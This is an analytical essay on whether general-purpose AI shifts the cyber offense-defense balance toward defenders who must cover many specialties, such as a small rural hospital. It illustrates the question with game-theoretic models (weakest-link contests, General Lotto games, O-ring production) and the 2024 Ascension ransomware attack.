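# Does general-purpose AI favor roles that need breadth over roles that need depth?

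## What does it mean for a role to need breadth or depth?

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. One model can write code, answer a chemist's question and draft a letter to a supplier. Hardly anyone is good at all three, but the model is at least passable at each. This raises the question of whether it helps more in work that needs adequate skill in many fields or in work that needs great skill in one. The answer matters most in a conflict, because whatever one side gains comes at the other's expense.

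A small rural hospital might have two people in charge of computer security. They have to protect the email system, the servers that hold patient records, the scanners and pumps on the network, the connections to outside suppliers, and a few hundred staff who might click on malicious links, because an intruder needs only one way in. This staffing is realistic. In TechTarget's *Understaffed, underfunded*, the consultant Jackie Mattingly describes rural hospitals with "two to five people doing the work of 20", and Jim Roeder, who runs IT at a rural health system in Minnesota, estimates that everyone at such a hospital does about five different jobs a day. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *On the Edge* (2025) reports that only 14% of healthcare organizations say their IT security teams are fully staffed.

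Those two people hold a breadth role, one whose result depends on adequate skill in many specialties at once. The result of a depth role, such as that of a cryptographer who spends years on one cipher, depends on very high skill in a single specialty. A front is any place or specialty in which an attacker can beat the hospital. An attack path is a complete sequence of steps an attacker takes to reach the goal, for example from the first deceptive email to the stolen records.

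A skill floor is the lowest level of skill that a person, team or model has among the specialties a task needs, and a skill peak is the highest level it has in any one specialty. *Entrepreneurship* (Lazear, 2003) uses this difference in a small model of starting companies. In Lazear's model, each person has two skills, x₁ and x₂. A specialist earns max(x₁, x₂), the value of the better skill. A founder has to be competent at everything and earns λ·min(x₁, x₂), where λ is the market price of entrepreneurial talent. A founder earns more than a specialist only if λ·min(x₁, x₂) is greater than max(x₁, x₂).

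Lazear gives the example of two students with the same total score on a college entrance test. One has 800 in mathematics and 400 in verbal skills, and the other has 600 in each. Founding a company pays for the balanced student if λ is above 1, but for the lopsided student only if λ is above 2.

Suppose each student also had an AI assistant, which Lazear's example did not include, that scores 550 in both subjects, and could hand over whatever it does better. The lopsided student's lower score would rise from 400 to 550 while her higher score stayed at 800, so the λ she needs would fall from 2 to about 1.45. The balanced student would gain nothing. If the assistant instead scored 700 in mathematics and 350 in verbal skills, it would raise neither student's lower score. The lopsided student would gain nothing, while the balanced student's higher score would rise from 600 to 700, which would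 help only a specialist.

Lazear grants that pure minimums and maximums are extreme, and a real hospital's performance does not fall to the level of its worst skill. He adds that founders can hire others to do the work but must know enough about each field to judge the applicants. Likewise, a two-person team that hands device security to an AI model has to tell good advice from bad.

### Two sayings that pull in opposite directions

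When AI helps both sides, we should measure the offense-defense balance, which compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the term to military strategy and uses it in roughly this sense. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) points out that the term can also refer to the damage attackers do, the leverage a threat gives them, or even inconvenience, such as the thirty passwords an office worker has to remember. Spending is also hard to measure, since estimates of what an offensive cyber operation costs differ by six orders of magnitude. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks it is more useful to ask which way AI will push the balance than to settle where it stands.

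Most discussion starts from the saying that the defender must always succeed, but the attacker only once. The IRA made the same point after its bomb failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, telling her that "we only have to be lucky once", while she would have to be lucky always (Irish Examiner, *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*). In computer security this is called the defender's dilemma, which is also the title of a report by Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) for the research organization RAND.

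There is an opposite saying, that the attacker must get past every layer of defense. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, the security writer Richard Bejtlich (2009) makes a similar argument, that a defender needs to detect only one sign of an intruder to start responding. The more machines the intruder touches, the more signs there are, so someone is more likely to notice a bigger break-in. He adds that the security team must be able to see those machines, and it often can't, because they belong to other departments.

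Lohn describes the same advantage as a series of barriers. An attacker may have to communicate with a victim's machine without being blocked by the firewall, install software without being detected by the antivirus program, and then issue commands without setting off any monitoring for odd behavior. One mistake can end the attempt. Some attacks face few barriers, though. A flaw named Heartbleed let attackers read other people's private information straight from the servers of ordinary websites.

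The 2024 attack on Ascension, one of the largest nonprofit hospital systems in the United States, fits both sayings. Wyden (2025), a senator's letter asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Microsoft, recounts what Ascension told his staff. A contractor on an Ascension laptop ran a web search, clicked on a malicious result and opened the file it delivered. That one success gave the hackers a single infected laptop. They still had to move through the network, crack the password of a privileged account and take control of the server that manages user accounts before they could push ransomware, which locks up files until the victim pays, to thousands of computers and steal the data of 5.6 million patients. Many of Ascension's hospitals lost the use of their computers and suspended surgeries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Wyden Says Microsoft Flaws Led to Hack of US Hospital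 System* (2025). Wyden wrote to blame Microsoft, so his view of who was at fault deserves some caution, but the order of events comes from Ascension.

The sayings are compatible because they are about different things. Within one campaign, the attacker must defeat the whole set of defenses, as Lohn puts it, but for many goals one successful campaign is enough. A defender with several layers therefore needs to stop every attack path at some point, but not at every point. A defender with only one layer is in the harsher position that the first saying describes, where a loss on any front means losing everything.

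### Nine arguments for each side

Lohn reviewed the literature on cyber conflict and collected the reasons people have given for thinking one side has an advantage.

| Arguments for a defender's advantage | Arguments for an attacker's advantage |
|---|---|
| Defenders decide how the network looks | Attackers need one success |
| Defenders can limit damage and recover | Attackers choose whom to strike |
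| Defenders can watch their own networks | Attackers choose when to strike |
| Defenders can supply their own computing power | Attackers choose their goal |
| Attackers must get through all the defenses | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defenders must keep systems running |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk escalation | The same weakness recurs in many systems |
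| Attackers lack legitimacy | Many systems depend on a few shared parts |

Lohn collected the arguments without weighing them, so the tie at nine apiece isn't meaningful. He asked how AI at several levels of ability, from the fallible assistants of early 2025 to systems better than any human expert, would change each advantage. He found that AI strengthens some, weakens others and leaves a few unchanged, and that several could go either way.

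Lohn's treatment of the "one success" argument shows why. In his example, a superior defensive AI finds and fixes a million weaknesses, while an inferior offensive AI finds only a thousand. The attacker has an opening if even one of its thousand is missing from the million. If both systems draw at random from a common pool, the attacker's chances depend heavily on the pool's size. With two million weaknesses in the pool, about half of the attacker's thousand would still be open. Lohn also considers the case where the better system finds everything the worse one finds and more, which leaves the attacker with nothing. Which case is closer to the truth is an empirical question.

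Lohn has since become more pessimistic about layered defense. In a December 2025 opinion piece, summarized in CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), he warned that layered defense may fail against AI-assisted attackers who adapt and work at large scale.

### The argument from breadth

The case that general-purpose AI favors defenders because it is general can be set out in four premises.

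1. AI's competence is broad and fairly even across fields.
2. Defenders lack more of the specialties they need than attackers do.
3. Filling those gaps strengthens the fronts where defenders are weakest.
4. Defenders can put AI to work as quickly and as reliably as attackers can.

If all four hold, AI raises the defender's minimum skill level by more than it helps the attacker, and the balance moves toward defense. However, any one of them can fail even if the other three hold.

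The argument is stronger on breadth than on evenness. Lohn observes that cybersecurity includes reverse engineering, network architecture, compiler design, anomaly detection and web interfaces, and that no human is expert in all of its parts. An AI model might be, but it may not be equally good at each. Bengio and colleagues called AI's abilities "jagged" in February 2026. Leading systems answered expert-level science questions yet had trouble counting objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in long tasks. Whether such weaknesses matter to the hospital depends on where they fall. Trouble counting objects would not harm it, but if the model does not know the make of pump the hospital bought, the pump remains as open to attack as before.

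It is easy to believe that a rural hospital has larger gaps than its attackers, but hard to believe this of a major bank, which can pay skilled people to watch its network around the clock. The comparison also depends on the attackers' gaps, so the hospital's troubles alone can't show that defenders have the larger ones. Some attackers are nation-states with large teams. Others, such as terrorist groups, have historically had little technical ability, and Lohn thinks limited access to expertise may be why they have carried out so few cyber operations. Attackers like these may well have larger gaps than the defenders they face.

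Covering many areas takes the capacity to do the work as well as knowledge of what to do. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's task group interviewed 42 executives at hospitals and clinics short of resources and concluded, as TechTarget reports, that most of them know what needs doing but lack the capacity to do it. If they lack staff and money, an AI model that only gives advice won't fix the shortage, which is a problem for the argument that AI favors breadth. A model that does the work could help. Lohn notes that a standard American guide to securing information systems runs to almost 500 pages, much of it more laborious than difficult, and expects AI to help small organizations carry it out.

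At Ascension, the hackers cracked the privileged account with a technique that exploits an encryption method from the 1980s, which Windows still supported by default. Wyden notes that the US cybersecurity agency had told the health sector to disable that method in December 2023, two months before the break-in. A competent AI adviser could have helped if Ascension left the method enabled out of ignorance, but would have helped much less if Ascension feared breaking an aging clinical system that relied on it.

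Lohn says defenders face two disadvantages in putting AI to work. Their systems have to stay up, and a faulty security update can take them down, as one from the company CrowdStrike did when it grounded airlines in 2024. They also need approval to buy a tool, wipe a machine or shut down a process, while a criminal can just load new software and try it. But he also sees an advantage for defenders, who can run as large a model as they can afford on their own hardware, whereas an attacker inside someone else's network has to keep computing and traffic small enough to escape notice. So this premise may hold for some tasks but not others.

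A rival argument accepts that AI is broad but draws the opposite conclusion, because a narrow attacker with AI can try every front. Suppose a hospital defends four of its five fronts well and one badly, and an intruder knows how to attack only one kind of front. If chance decides which kind, the intruder has a one in five chance of being able to attack the weak front. With a model that is competent on all five, the intruder is certain to be able to attack it. But if the hospital gets the same model first, it may fix the weak front before anyone tries it.

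The one-in-five figure makes the hospital look safer than it is, however, because attackers often choose whom to strike. A criminal who has only one trick and will take any victim can scan the internet for places where it works, and Lohn notes that such scans are already simple. AI's breadth adds little for that criminal, but far more for someone who wants to get into this particular hospital. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says AI has helped defenders cover more ground in the past but warns that newer systems may help attackers disproportionately.

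Four fields provide evidence on which argument is closer to the truth. In the search for software flaws, attackers and defenders look for the same mistakes, often in the same code, and a single specialty can decide the outcome. Security operations is the hospital team's daily job of watching networks and responding to alarms. In fraud, many of the fronts a bank has to defend are its customers, and a swindler needs only one of them to believe the story. In biology, an attacker may need several laboratory skills, while the defender's work ranges from detecting an outbreak to making and distributing a vaccine.

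## What happens when a defender must hold every front?

A hospital with a single layer of defense succeeds only if it holds every front, which is called the weakest-link rule. Its attacker is under the best-shot rule and needs to win on only one front. The economist Jack Hirshleifer coined the term "weakest-link" in 1983 for an island ringed by dikes, which floods if any one of them gives way (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, 2018).

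Suppose the hospital stops 95% of attacks on each front, and the outcomes on different fronts are independent. It then survives an attack on all five of its fronts 77% of the time. With twenty fronts, it would survive 36% of the time.

Unlike the sea pressing on a line of dikes, attackers look for the weakest point. Attackers and defenders also both decide how much effort to make and where to put it. Economists use game theory to look for an equilibrium, a pair of plans such that neither side could do better by changing only its own.

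### When defense stops paying for itself

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, studied a contest in which luck plays a large part. The defender's chance of holding each front is its share of the total effort both sides put in there, so a defender who puts in three times the attacker's effort has a 3/4 chance of holding that front. Neither side gets its effort back, and the defender wins its prize only if it holds every front. Clark and Konrad found that with enough fronts the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if it has an advantage on each one. In equilibrium, the defender sometimes surrenders without making any effort.

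Kovenock and colleagues give the exact threshold for the version in which neither side has a built-in advantage. With n fronts, the defender's payoff is zero if holding every front is worth less to the defender than n−1 times what breaking in is worth to the attacker. A defender with five times as much at stake as the attacker therefore has a positive payoff with five fronts, but a payoff of zero with six or more.

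A defender whose average payoff is zero can still win some of the time. In one of their settings with four fronts, winning is worth 200 to the defender and 80 to the attacker. The defender surrenders one time in six. Otherwise it spends about 15.8 on each front against the attacker's 5.3, which gives it a 3/4 chance on each front and a 32% chance of holding all four. Its expected winnings are then about 63, which is also what it spends across the four fronts, so its average payoff is zero. Counting the surrenders, it holds all four fronts about 26% of the time.

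A hospital in that position would have no financial reason to defend itself rather than give up. This might help explain why some organizations spend so little on security, though *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* offers a simpler explanation, that their leaders don't expect an attack.

In Clark and Konrad's equilibrium, the attacker spreads its effort over every front because each extra unit of effort on the same front adds less to its chance of winning there than the one before. If the side that puts more effort into a front always wins it, the attacker instead picks one front at random and ignores the rest, while a defender who fights at all must still cover every front.

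Kovenock and colleagues tested both versions on 96 students at Purdue University, who played as attackers and defenders of four targets. In the version with luck, attackers should in theory attack all four targets, but they did so less than a quarter of the time and attacked at most one target more than half the time. The researchers suggest that concentrating came naturally to the students because one success was enough to win. Students spending tokens are very different from a ransomware gang, but the experiment gives some support to models in which the attacker concentrates on one front.

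### An attacker with five times the budget

In 1921, the mathematician Émile Borel wrote down the first model in which whichever side is stronger on a front wins it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) traces the history of these models. A 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force popularized the name "Colonel Blotto" for a game in which two commanders divide fixed budgets among several battlefields, and the larger force on each battlefield wins it. No one worked out how sides with unequal budgets should play over three or more equally valuable battlefields until 2006. Much of the recent work uses an easier variant, the General Lotto game, in which each side has to stay within its budget only on average.

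In the ordinary General Lotto game, each side keeps the value of the fronts it wins, and the number of fronts doesn't affect the share each side can expect. A defender with a budget of 10 facing an attacker with a budget of 2 keeps 90% of the value on average, whether there are two fronts or two hundred.

Under the weakest-link rule the number matters a great deal. If the defender has budget X, the attacker has budget Y and there are n fronts, then the chance of holding is:

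- 1 − nY/(2X), if X is at least nY
- X/(2nY), if X is less than nY

Paarporn and Marden point out that this is the ordinary result with the attacker's budget multiplied by the number of fronts. The defender with a budget of 10 against the attacker's 2 holds every front 50% of the time when there are five and 25% when there are ten. The defender's budget has to grow in proportion to the number of fronts to keep the same odds.

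The multiplier comes from the attacker's freedom to strike anywhere. In equilibrium, the attacker puts its whole budget on one randomly chosen front. The defender can't tell which front that is, so it puts the same amount on all of them. If the attacker knew how to strike only one front, and the defender knew which, the defender could put its whole budget there and the multiplier would disappear. An attacker can therefore gain from breadth even if it never uses more than one specialty at a time.

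### When each specialty counts separately

A single budget implies that the hospital can turn a unit of email security into a unit of pump security whenever it likes. Skills aren't so easy to convert. Paarporn, Aghajan and Marden (2025), in *Allocation of Heterogeneous Resources in General Lotto Games*, give each side a separate budget for each type of resource, and their examples include protection against malware and against social engineering, which means tricking people into letting an attacker in. The types can stand for specialties. Let X_t be the defender's strength in specialty t, and let Y_t be the attacker's. To hold, the defender must at least match the attacker in every specialty. The result depends on one number:

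α = Y₁/X₁ + Y₂/X₂ + … + Yₙ/Xₙ

The chance of holding is 1 − α/2 if α is at most 1, and 1/(2α) if α is greater than 1.

The proof gives each side a plan that guarantees it this result whatever the other side does. When α is at most 1, the defender draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and fields a strength of 2X_t·U in each specialty t, which averages X_t, as the budget requires. An attack of strength y_t gets through only if U is below y_t/(2X_t), which happens with a chance of at most y_t/(2X_t). Summing these bounds over the specialties and averaging over the attacker's choices gives the attacker at most an α/2 chance of success, so the defender holds with a chance of at least 1 − α/2.

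The attacker can prevent the defender from doing any better. It attacks at most one specialty at a time, choosing specialty t with probability Y_t/X_t and using a random strength between 0 and 2X_t, so its average strength in t is Y_t. A defender whose strength in t averages X_t can stop such an attack at most half the time. The total probability of an attack is α, so the attacker succeeds with probability at least α/2.

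If α is greater than 1, the attacker always attacks, and the defender is too weak to resist every time. The defender's best plan is to field α times its usual strength with probability 1/α and leave everything undefended the rest of the time. When it does defend, it holds half the time, so its overall chance of holding is 1/(2α).

A real security team can't be twice as good at email on some days and absent on others, so this randomness is the least realistic part of the model. It is more plausible if it represents each side's uncertainty about the other's strength. Paarporn and Marden also note that in the ordinary game, letting budgets balance only on average makes little difference once there are about ten battlefields.

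Because X_t is in the denominator, the defender's weakest specialties dominate the sum, provided the attacker has some skill in them. If the defender has no strength in a specialty where the attacker has some, α is infinite and the chance of holding every front is zero. A specialty in which the attacker has no skill adds nothing to α, however weak the defender is there.

### Giving both sides the same AI

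In an invented example that isn't from the paper, a hospital has a strength of 10 in email security, server security and staff training, but only 1 in medical devices and supplier connections. Its attacker has a strength of 1 in email, 0.5 in servers and 0 in the other three areas. General-purpose AI then adds 1 to its user's strength in every area.

| Situation | Defender's strengths | Attacker's strengths | α | Chance of holding |
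|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow attacker, no AI | 10, 10, 10, 1, 1 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.15 | 0.925 |
| Only the defender has AI | 11, 11, 11, 2, 2 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| Only the attacker has AI | 10, 10, 10, 1, 1 | 2, 1.5, 1, 1, 1 | 2.45 | 0.20 |
| Both have AI | 11, 11, 11, 2, 2 | 2, 1.5, 1, 1, 1 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| Broad attacker, no AI | 10, 10, 10, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4.60 | 0.11 |
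| Broad attacker, both have AI | 11, 11, 11, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.82 | 0.13 |

When only the hospital gets AI, its strength doubles in its two weak specialties, devices and supplier connections, but its chance of holding off the attacker rises only from 0.925 to 0.93. The hospital had been relying, without knowing it, on the attacker's inability to exploit those weaknesses, so the small gain comes from improvements elsewhere. When both sides get AI, the attacker can exploit them, and the hospital's chance drops to 0.35.

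The broad attacker already had a strength of 2 everywhere, twice the hospital's strength in its weak specialties. Adding 1 to both sides lowers that ratio from 2 to 1.5, so the hospital gains slightly.

Adding the same amount to X_t and Y_t always moves the ratio Y_t/X_t toward 1, so the defender loses ground in specialties where it is ahead and gains ground where it is behind. For a small equal addition, the defender gains overall only if the sum of (X_t − Y_t)/X_t² over all specialties is negative. Dividing by X_t² gives by far the most weight to the defender's weakest specialties, so to gain overall, it mostly needs to be behind its attackers in those. A defender with large gaps can therefore still lose from shared AI if its attackers had larger gaps in the same specialties.

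The gain against the broad attacker doesn't last, either. The hospital's chance of holding every front peaks at about 0.14, when AI adds roughly 3 to each side. Larger additions also shrink the hospital's lead in its three strong specialties, and the chance falls toward 0.10. The chance against the narrow attacker approaches the same value. When AI adds much more than people's own skills, every ratio is close to 1, α is close to the number of fronts, n, and the chance of holding is close to 1/(2n), or 0.10 with five fronts.

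AI might also replace weak skills without adding to strong ones, like the assistant that Lazear's students could hand work to. If each side uses AI only where the AI is better, an AI with a strength of 1 doesn't help the hospital, since its weakest specialties are already at 1. The same AI raises the narrow attacker to 1 in every specialty, and the hospital's chance of holding falls from 0.925 to 0.22.

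By contrast, if AI multiplies every X_t and every Y_t by the same number, each ratio stays the same and so does α. A specialty in which the attacker has no skill stays safe, because twice zero is still zero. An AI that makes experts faster without teaching novices anything would therefore leave the narrow attacker's gaps in place, while one that gives novices basic competence would fill them. Much of the disagreement about shared AI is over which of these it resembles more.

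These examples also assume that AI can be on every front at once. If a hospital has limited computing power, or only two people to supervise the AI's work, it must choose where to use the AI. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) models this choice with a specialist resource that works against one type of attack and a generalist resource that the defender can split between two types. In this model, flexibility helps most when specialists are scarce.

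In their illustration, the attacker has a strength of 3 in the first type of attack and 1 in the second, and the generalist is 80% as effective as the specialist against the first. With 2 units of specialist and 4 of generalist, their formula gives the defender a 38% chance of holding against both, compared with 29% if the generalist could work only against the second type. With 8 units of specialist, the best plan uses the generalist only against the second type, so its flexibility adds nothing. This supports the idea that AI would do more for a rural hospital than for a major bank. However, only the defender has a flexible resource in their model, and attackers can also use general-purpose AI. They leave the case of flexible attackers to future work.

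### When strength has a price

Paarporn and colleagues also solve a version in which each side first buys its strength. Each side has its own unit cost in each specialty, and winning is worth 1 to either side. Let r be the sum, over all specialties, of the defender's unit cost divided by the attacker's. In equilibrium both sides spend the same amount, and the defender's chance of holding is the same function as before, with r in place of α.

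Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a unit of defense costs a tenth as much as a unit of attack in three specialties and half as much in the other two. Defense is cheaper in all five, but r is 1.3, so the defender holds them all only 38% of the time. With five specialties, the defender has better than even odds only if defense costs, on average, less than a fifth as much as attack.

If AI halves the defender's costs in its two expensive specialties, r falls to 0.8 and the chance of holding rises to 60%. Halving its costs in the three cheap ones instead would raise the chance only to 43%. This is the best case for the argument from breadth, since the same proportional saving helps far more in the specialties where the defender is weakest. But it assumes that the attacker's costs stay the same. If AI also halves those in the same two specialties, r returns to 1.3.

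The payoffs follow the same pattern. At r = 1.3, each side spends about 0.38. The defender's expected winnings are also 0.38, so it nets nothing, while the attacker nets 0.23. At r = 0.8, each side spends 0.40, the defender nets 0.20 and the attacker nets nothing. (The printed theorem gives the profiting side a larger payoff because it doesn't subtract that side's spending.) As in Clark and Konrad's model, a defender with too many expensive fronts does no better by fighting than by giving up.

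### When defenders can run out of holes to fix

In the Lotto games, an attacker can always overpower a front by bringing more strength, but that isn't true of every front. Once a hospital has patched a software flaw, for example, no amount of extra effort will let an attacker use that flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied such cases in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* and found that when both sides invest more, the increase helps attackers if investment is low and defenders if it is high.

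In their model, a system has N software flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D, also at random. On average, the defender misses A × (N − D)/N of the flaws the attacker found. Lohn's example of an attacker with a thousand weaknesses, about half of them still open, is one case of this formula.

Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides find the same number. If each finds one, the attacker expects to have 0.9 usable flaws. The expected number peaks at 2.5 when each finds five, then falls to 0.9 when each finds nine and to zero when each finds all ten. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Later the defender has found nearly all of them, so few are left for the attacker to find alone.

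Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. A wall along half a border is much less than half as useful as a complete one, because the enemy can walk around it. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defense would plausibly have done better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources.

They give four conditions that together guarantee the pattern:

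- A defender who fully covers a point almost always holds it.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit a gap.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and has some success if it succeeds at any one.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, then 9% of the missiles get through. That means about one gets through in an attack of ten and nine in an attack of a hundred, so scaling up both sides only helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick staff, for later work. Phishing looks more like missile attacks than like software flaws, because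 training lowers the share of staff who click on a bad link but rarely brings it to zero.

Investment may also take longer to start helping defenders than the curve suggests. The model counts how many flaws the attacker has, but under the best-shot rule one may be enough. With ten flaws and equal searching, the attacker's expected number falls below one again only when each side finds nine, and with a thousand flaws, only when each side finds 999. The defender needs to find far fewer if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may overlap more in what they find than human searchers do.

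They also assume that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that defenders invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* objects that many don't. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. An organization that doesn't invest stays on the part of the curve where attackers gain, however good the available tools are.

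### Equal acceleration need not be neutral

Two models from 2026 add time as a factor. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), a flaw attracts more and more attackers until the defender has found it, worked through the queue of earlier flaws and installed a fix. The average number of successful attacks per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which the defender finds flaws and the defender's spare capacity to fix them. If either finding or fixing is too slow, a few flaws that stay open for a very long time push the average up without limit, however fast the other is.

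Something like the weakest-link rule applies to the defender's own work, even on a single front. Cosandal and colleagues prove that a defender who divides a fixed total capacity between finding flaws and fixing them does best when the rate of finding equals the spare capacity for fixing. An AI that finds flaws faster than a two-person team can install the fixes would soon stop helping.

They then let AI improve attack and defense by the same factor. In their example, the defender's capacity to fix flaws stays ahead, but the growth in attackers overtakes its ability to find them, and the average becomes unbounded. The harm comes from AI speeding up only some of the rates in their model, so the result is consistent with the rule that equal multiplication changes nothing. If AI sped up every rate equally, including the rates at which new flaws appear and attackers move on, everything would happen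 sooner but the number of attacks per flaw would stay the same.

In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) speed up the arrival of new flaws along with attack and repair, and find that successful attacks per unit of time can rise by a larger factor than the speed-up. In their model, a longer backlog spreads the same repair staff over more flaws and gives attackers more targets. Even without that effect, a hospital that faces twice as many attacks in a year and fails to stop the same share of them suffers twice as many break-ins.

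### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that losing one front means losing everything, but Ascension survived the 2024 attack. The results depend heavily on that assumption. In one General Lotto game, a defender with a budget of 10 holds ten fronts against an attacker with a budget of 2. The defender keeps everything only 25% of the time if one loss is total, but keeps 90% of the value on average if it loses only the fronts where it is beaten. Most real defenders are somewhere in between. A hospital can move closer to the second case without becoming more skilled by separating its networks, so that an infected laptop can't reach the pumps.

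Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model and the Lotto games also leave out recovery. Each has a single round, so nobody restores a system from backups or learns from the last attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that more rounds wouldn't usually change their pattern, but say they haven't explored this in depth. Good backups reduce both what a hospital can lose to ransomware and what a criminal can gain by attacking it.

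Layered defenses change the defender's odds even more. If five routes lead into the hospital and each has one barrier that stops 80% of attacks, the hospital survives an attempt on all five routes 33% of the time. With three such barriers on each route, it survives 96% of the time, provided the barriers fail independently. But an attacker whose AI defeats one barrier may well defeat the others in the same way, which would bring the figure back toward 33%. Paarporn and Marden describe extensions that combine the weakest-link and best-shot rules along the paths of a network, which suit a layered defense better than the weakest-link rule alone. In these extensions, the attacker must also complete several steps, and so needs several skills.

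Finally, real attackers can be deterred. The models that count effort as a loss capture part of this, since an attacker facing a determined defender sometimes doesn't attack because it wouldn't be worth the effort, but none of them includes the police. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that the threat of prison discourages attacks that would otherwise be profitable, and that a shortage of skilled criminals has limited attacks further. Lowering the attacker's expected gain has a large effect in Clark and Konrad's game. With four fronts and 200 at stake for the defender, cutting the attacker's prize from 80 to 40 raises the defender's chance of holding every front from 26% to 48% and removes any reason for the defender to surrender.

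## Do attackers need breadth too?

Most of the models above treat an attack as a single act, in which the attacker picks a front and applies its strength there. But the hackers who hit Ascension had to succeed at a series of steps, from infecting the first laptop to spreading the ransomware.

The saying that an attacker needs only one success applies to the choice of path, which follows the best-shot rule. If five paths lead into a hospital, an intruder can pick the one that best suits its skills. But every step on that path has to work, so completing it follows the weakest-link rule.

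How much breadth an attacker needs depends on how many steps the attack takes. Exploiting Heartbleed took about one step, so someone who knew that flaw and little else could do it. Insiders also need few steps. Lohn notes that they can do a lot of damage without much technical ability because they already have access. An outsider who wants to lock up a whole hospital's computers usually needs many more steps.

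### The stages of an intrusion

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides an intrusion into seven stages. The intruder researches the target, prepares a malicious file, delivers it, gets it to run, installs software that maintains access, sets up a channel for sending that software commands, and then carries out the goal of the intrusion, usually stealing data. The three, who worked at the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, called this sequence a kill chain, after a military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it.

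MITRE, an American nonprofit that keeps a widely used catalog of attackers' methods, now lists 15 goals that an intruder may pursue. They include stealing passwords, gaining higher-level permissions, moving from machine to machine, hiding, and disabling defenders' tools. Few intrusions involve all 15, but even a handful can call for quite different skills. Writing an email that a billing clerk will believe requires an understanding of people, while finding a new software flaw requires reading code patiently, and moving quietly through a network requires the knowledge of a good system administrator.

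Some targets also require specialized knowledge. Lohn points out that few people understand industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment in places such as power plants. He expects AI's knowledge of these systems to help attackers more than defenders, who already know their own equipment. He also notes that the stages of an attack tend to depend on one another in sequence, and that an intruder may have to repeat some of them, so one slow stage can keep the whole campaign slow even if the others speed up.

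### When every step has to work

Economists have a model for work of this kind. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the rubber seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although the shuttle's thousands of other parts included no such fault. In Kremer's model, making a product takes n tasks. A worker's skill at a task, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins the product one time in twenty, or someone who always takes 5% off its value. Leaving out capital, expected output is

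n × B × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where B is the output per worker if everyone does every task perfectly. Within one chain, quantity can't make up for quality. Two mediocre chefs, in one of Kremer's examples, don't add up to a good one.

For an intrusion, each q can stand for the chance that a step works, and their product for the chance that the whole intrusion succeeds. Suppose an attacker faces five steps, with a 0.95 chance of success at one, perhaps the deceptive email, but only a 0.3 chance at each of the other four. The chance that all five work is 0.95 × 0.3⁴, or 0.0077. Perfecting the email would increase that chance only to 0.0081. Improving the four weak steps to 0.7 each would increase it to 0.23, about thirty times the original figure.

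Under Lazear's rule for founders, where only the lowest skill counts, the same improvement would multiply the result by only 2.3. The gain is much larger here because the four shortfalls multiply. Each successive improvement also adds more than the last. Raising one weak step to 0.7 brings the attacker's chance of success to 0.018, raising two brings it to 0.042, and raising three brings it to 0.098. Raising the fourth adds more than the other three together. An AI model that helps with only three of an attacker's four weak steps therefore provides less than half of the possible gain, and it provides no gain if the attacker has no chance at the remaining step.

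Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's model to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks. They conclude that the structure of the bottlenecks matters and that the tasks' average exposure to automation is a poor guide. If an attack has five steps, an AI with a 0.9 chance at four of them and a 0.1 chance at the fifth completes it 6.6% of the time. An AI with the same average, 0.74, at every step completes it 22% of the time. But Gans and Goldfarb also describe a "focus" effect: workers who hand over some tasks have more time for the rest and do them better. A lone attacker could likewise leave four steps to the AI and concentrate on the fifth, so an uneven model may be more useful when working with a person than when working alone.

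The multiplication assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. But an intruder who understands a network well enough to get through one step is more likely to get through the next, so the chance of completing a long path is somewhat higher than the product.

### Trying again

Attackers can often repeat an attack as many times as they like, just as Kremer's firms can repeat their production process. If each try has a 0.0077 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 0.54. If each try has a 0.23 chance, 10 tries are enough to raise the chance of at least one success to 0.92.

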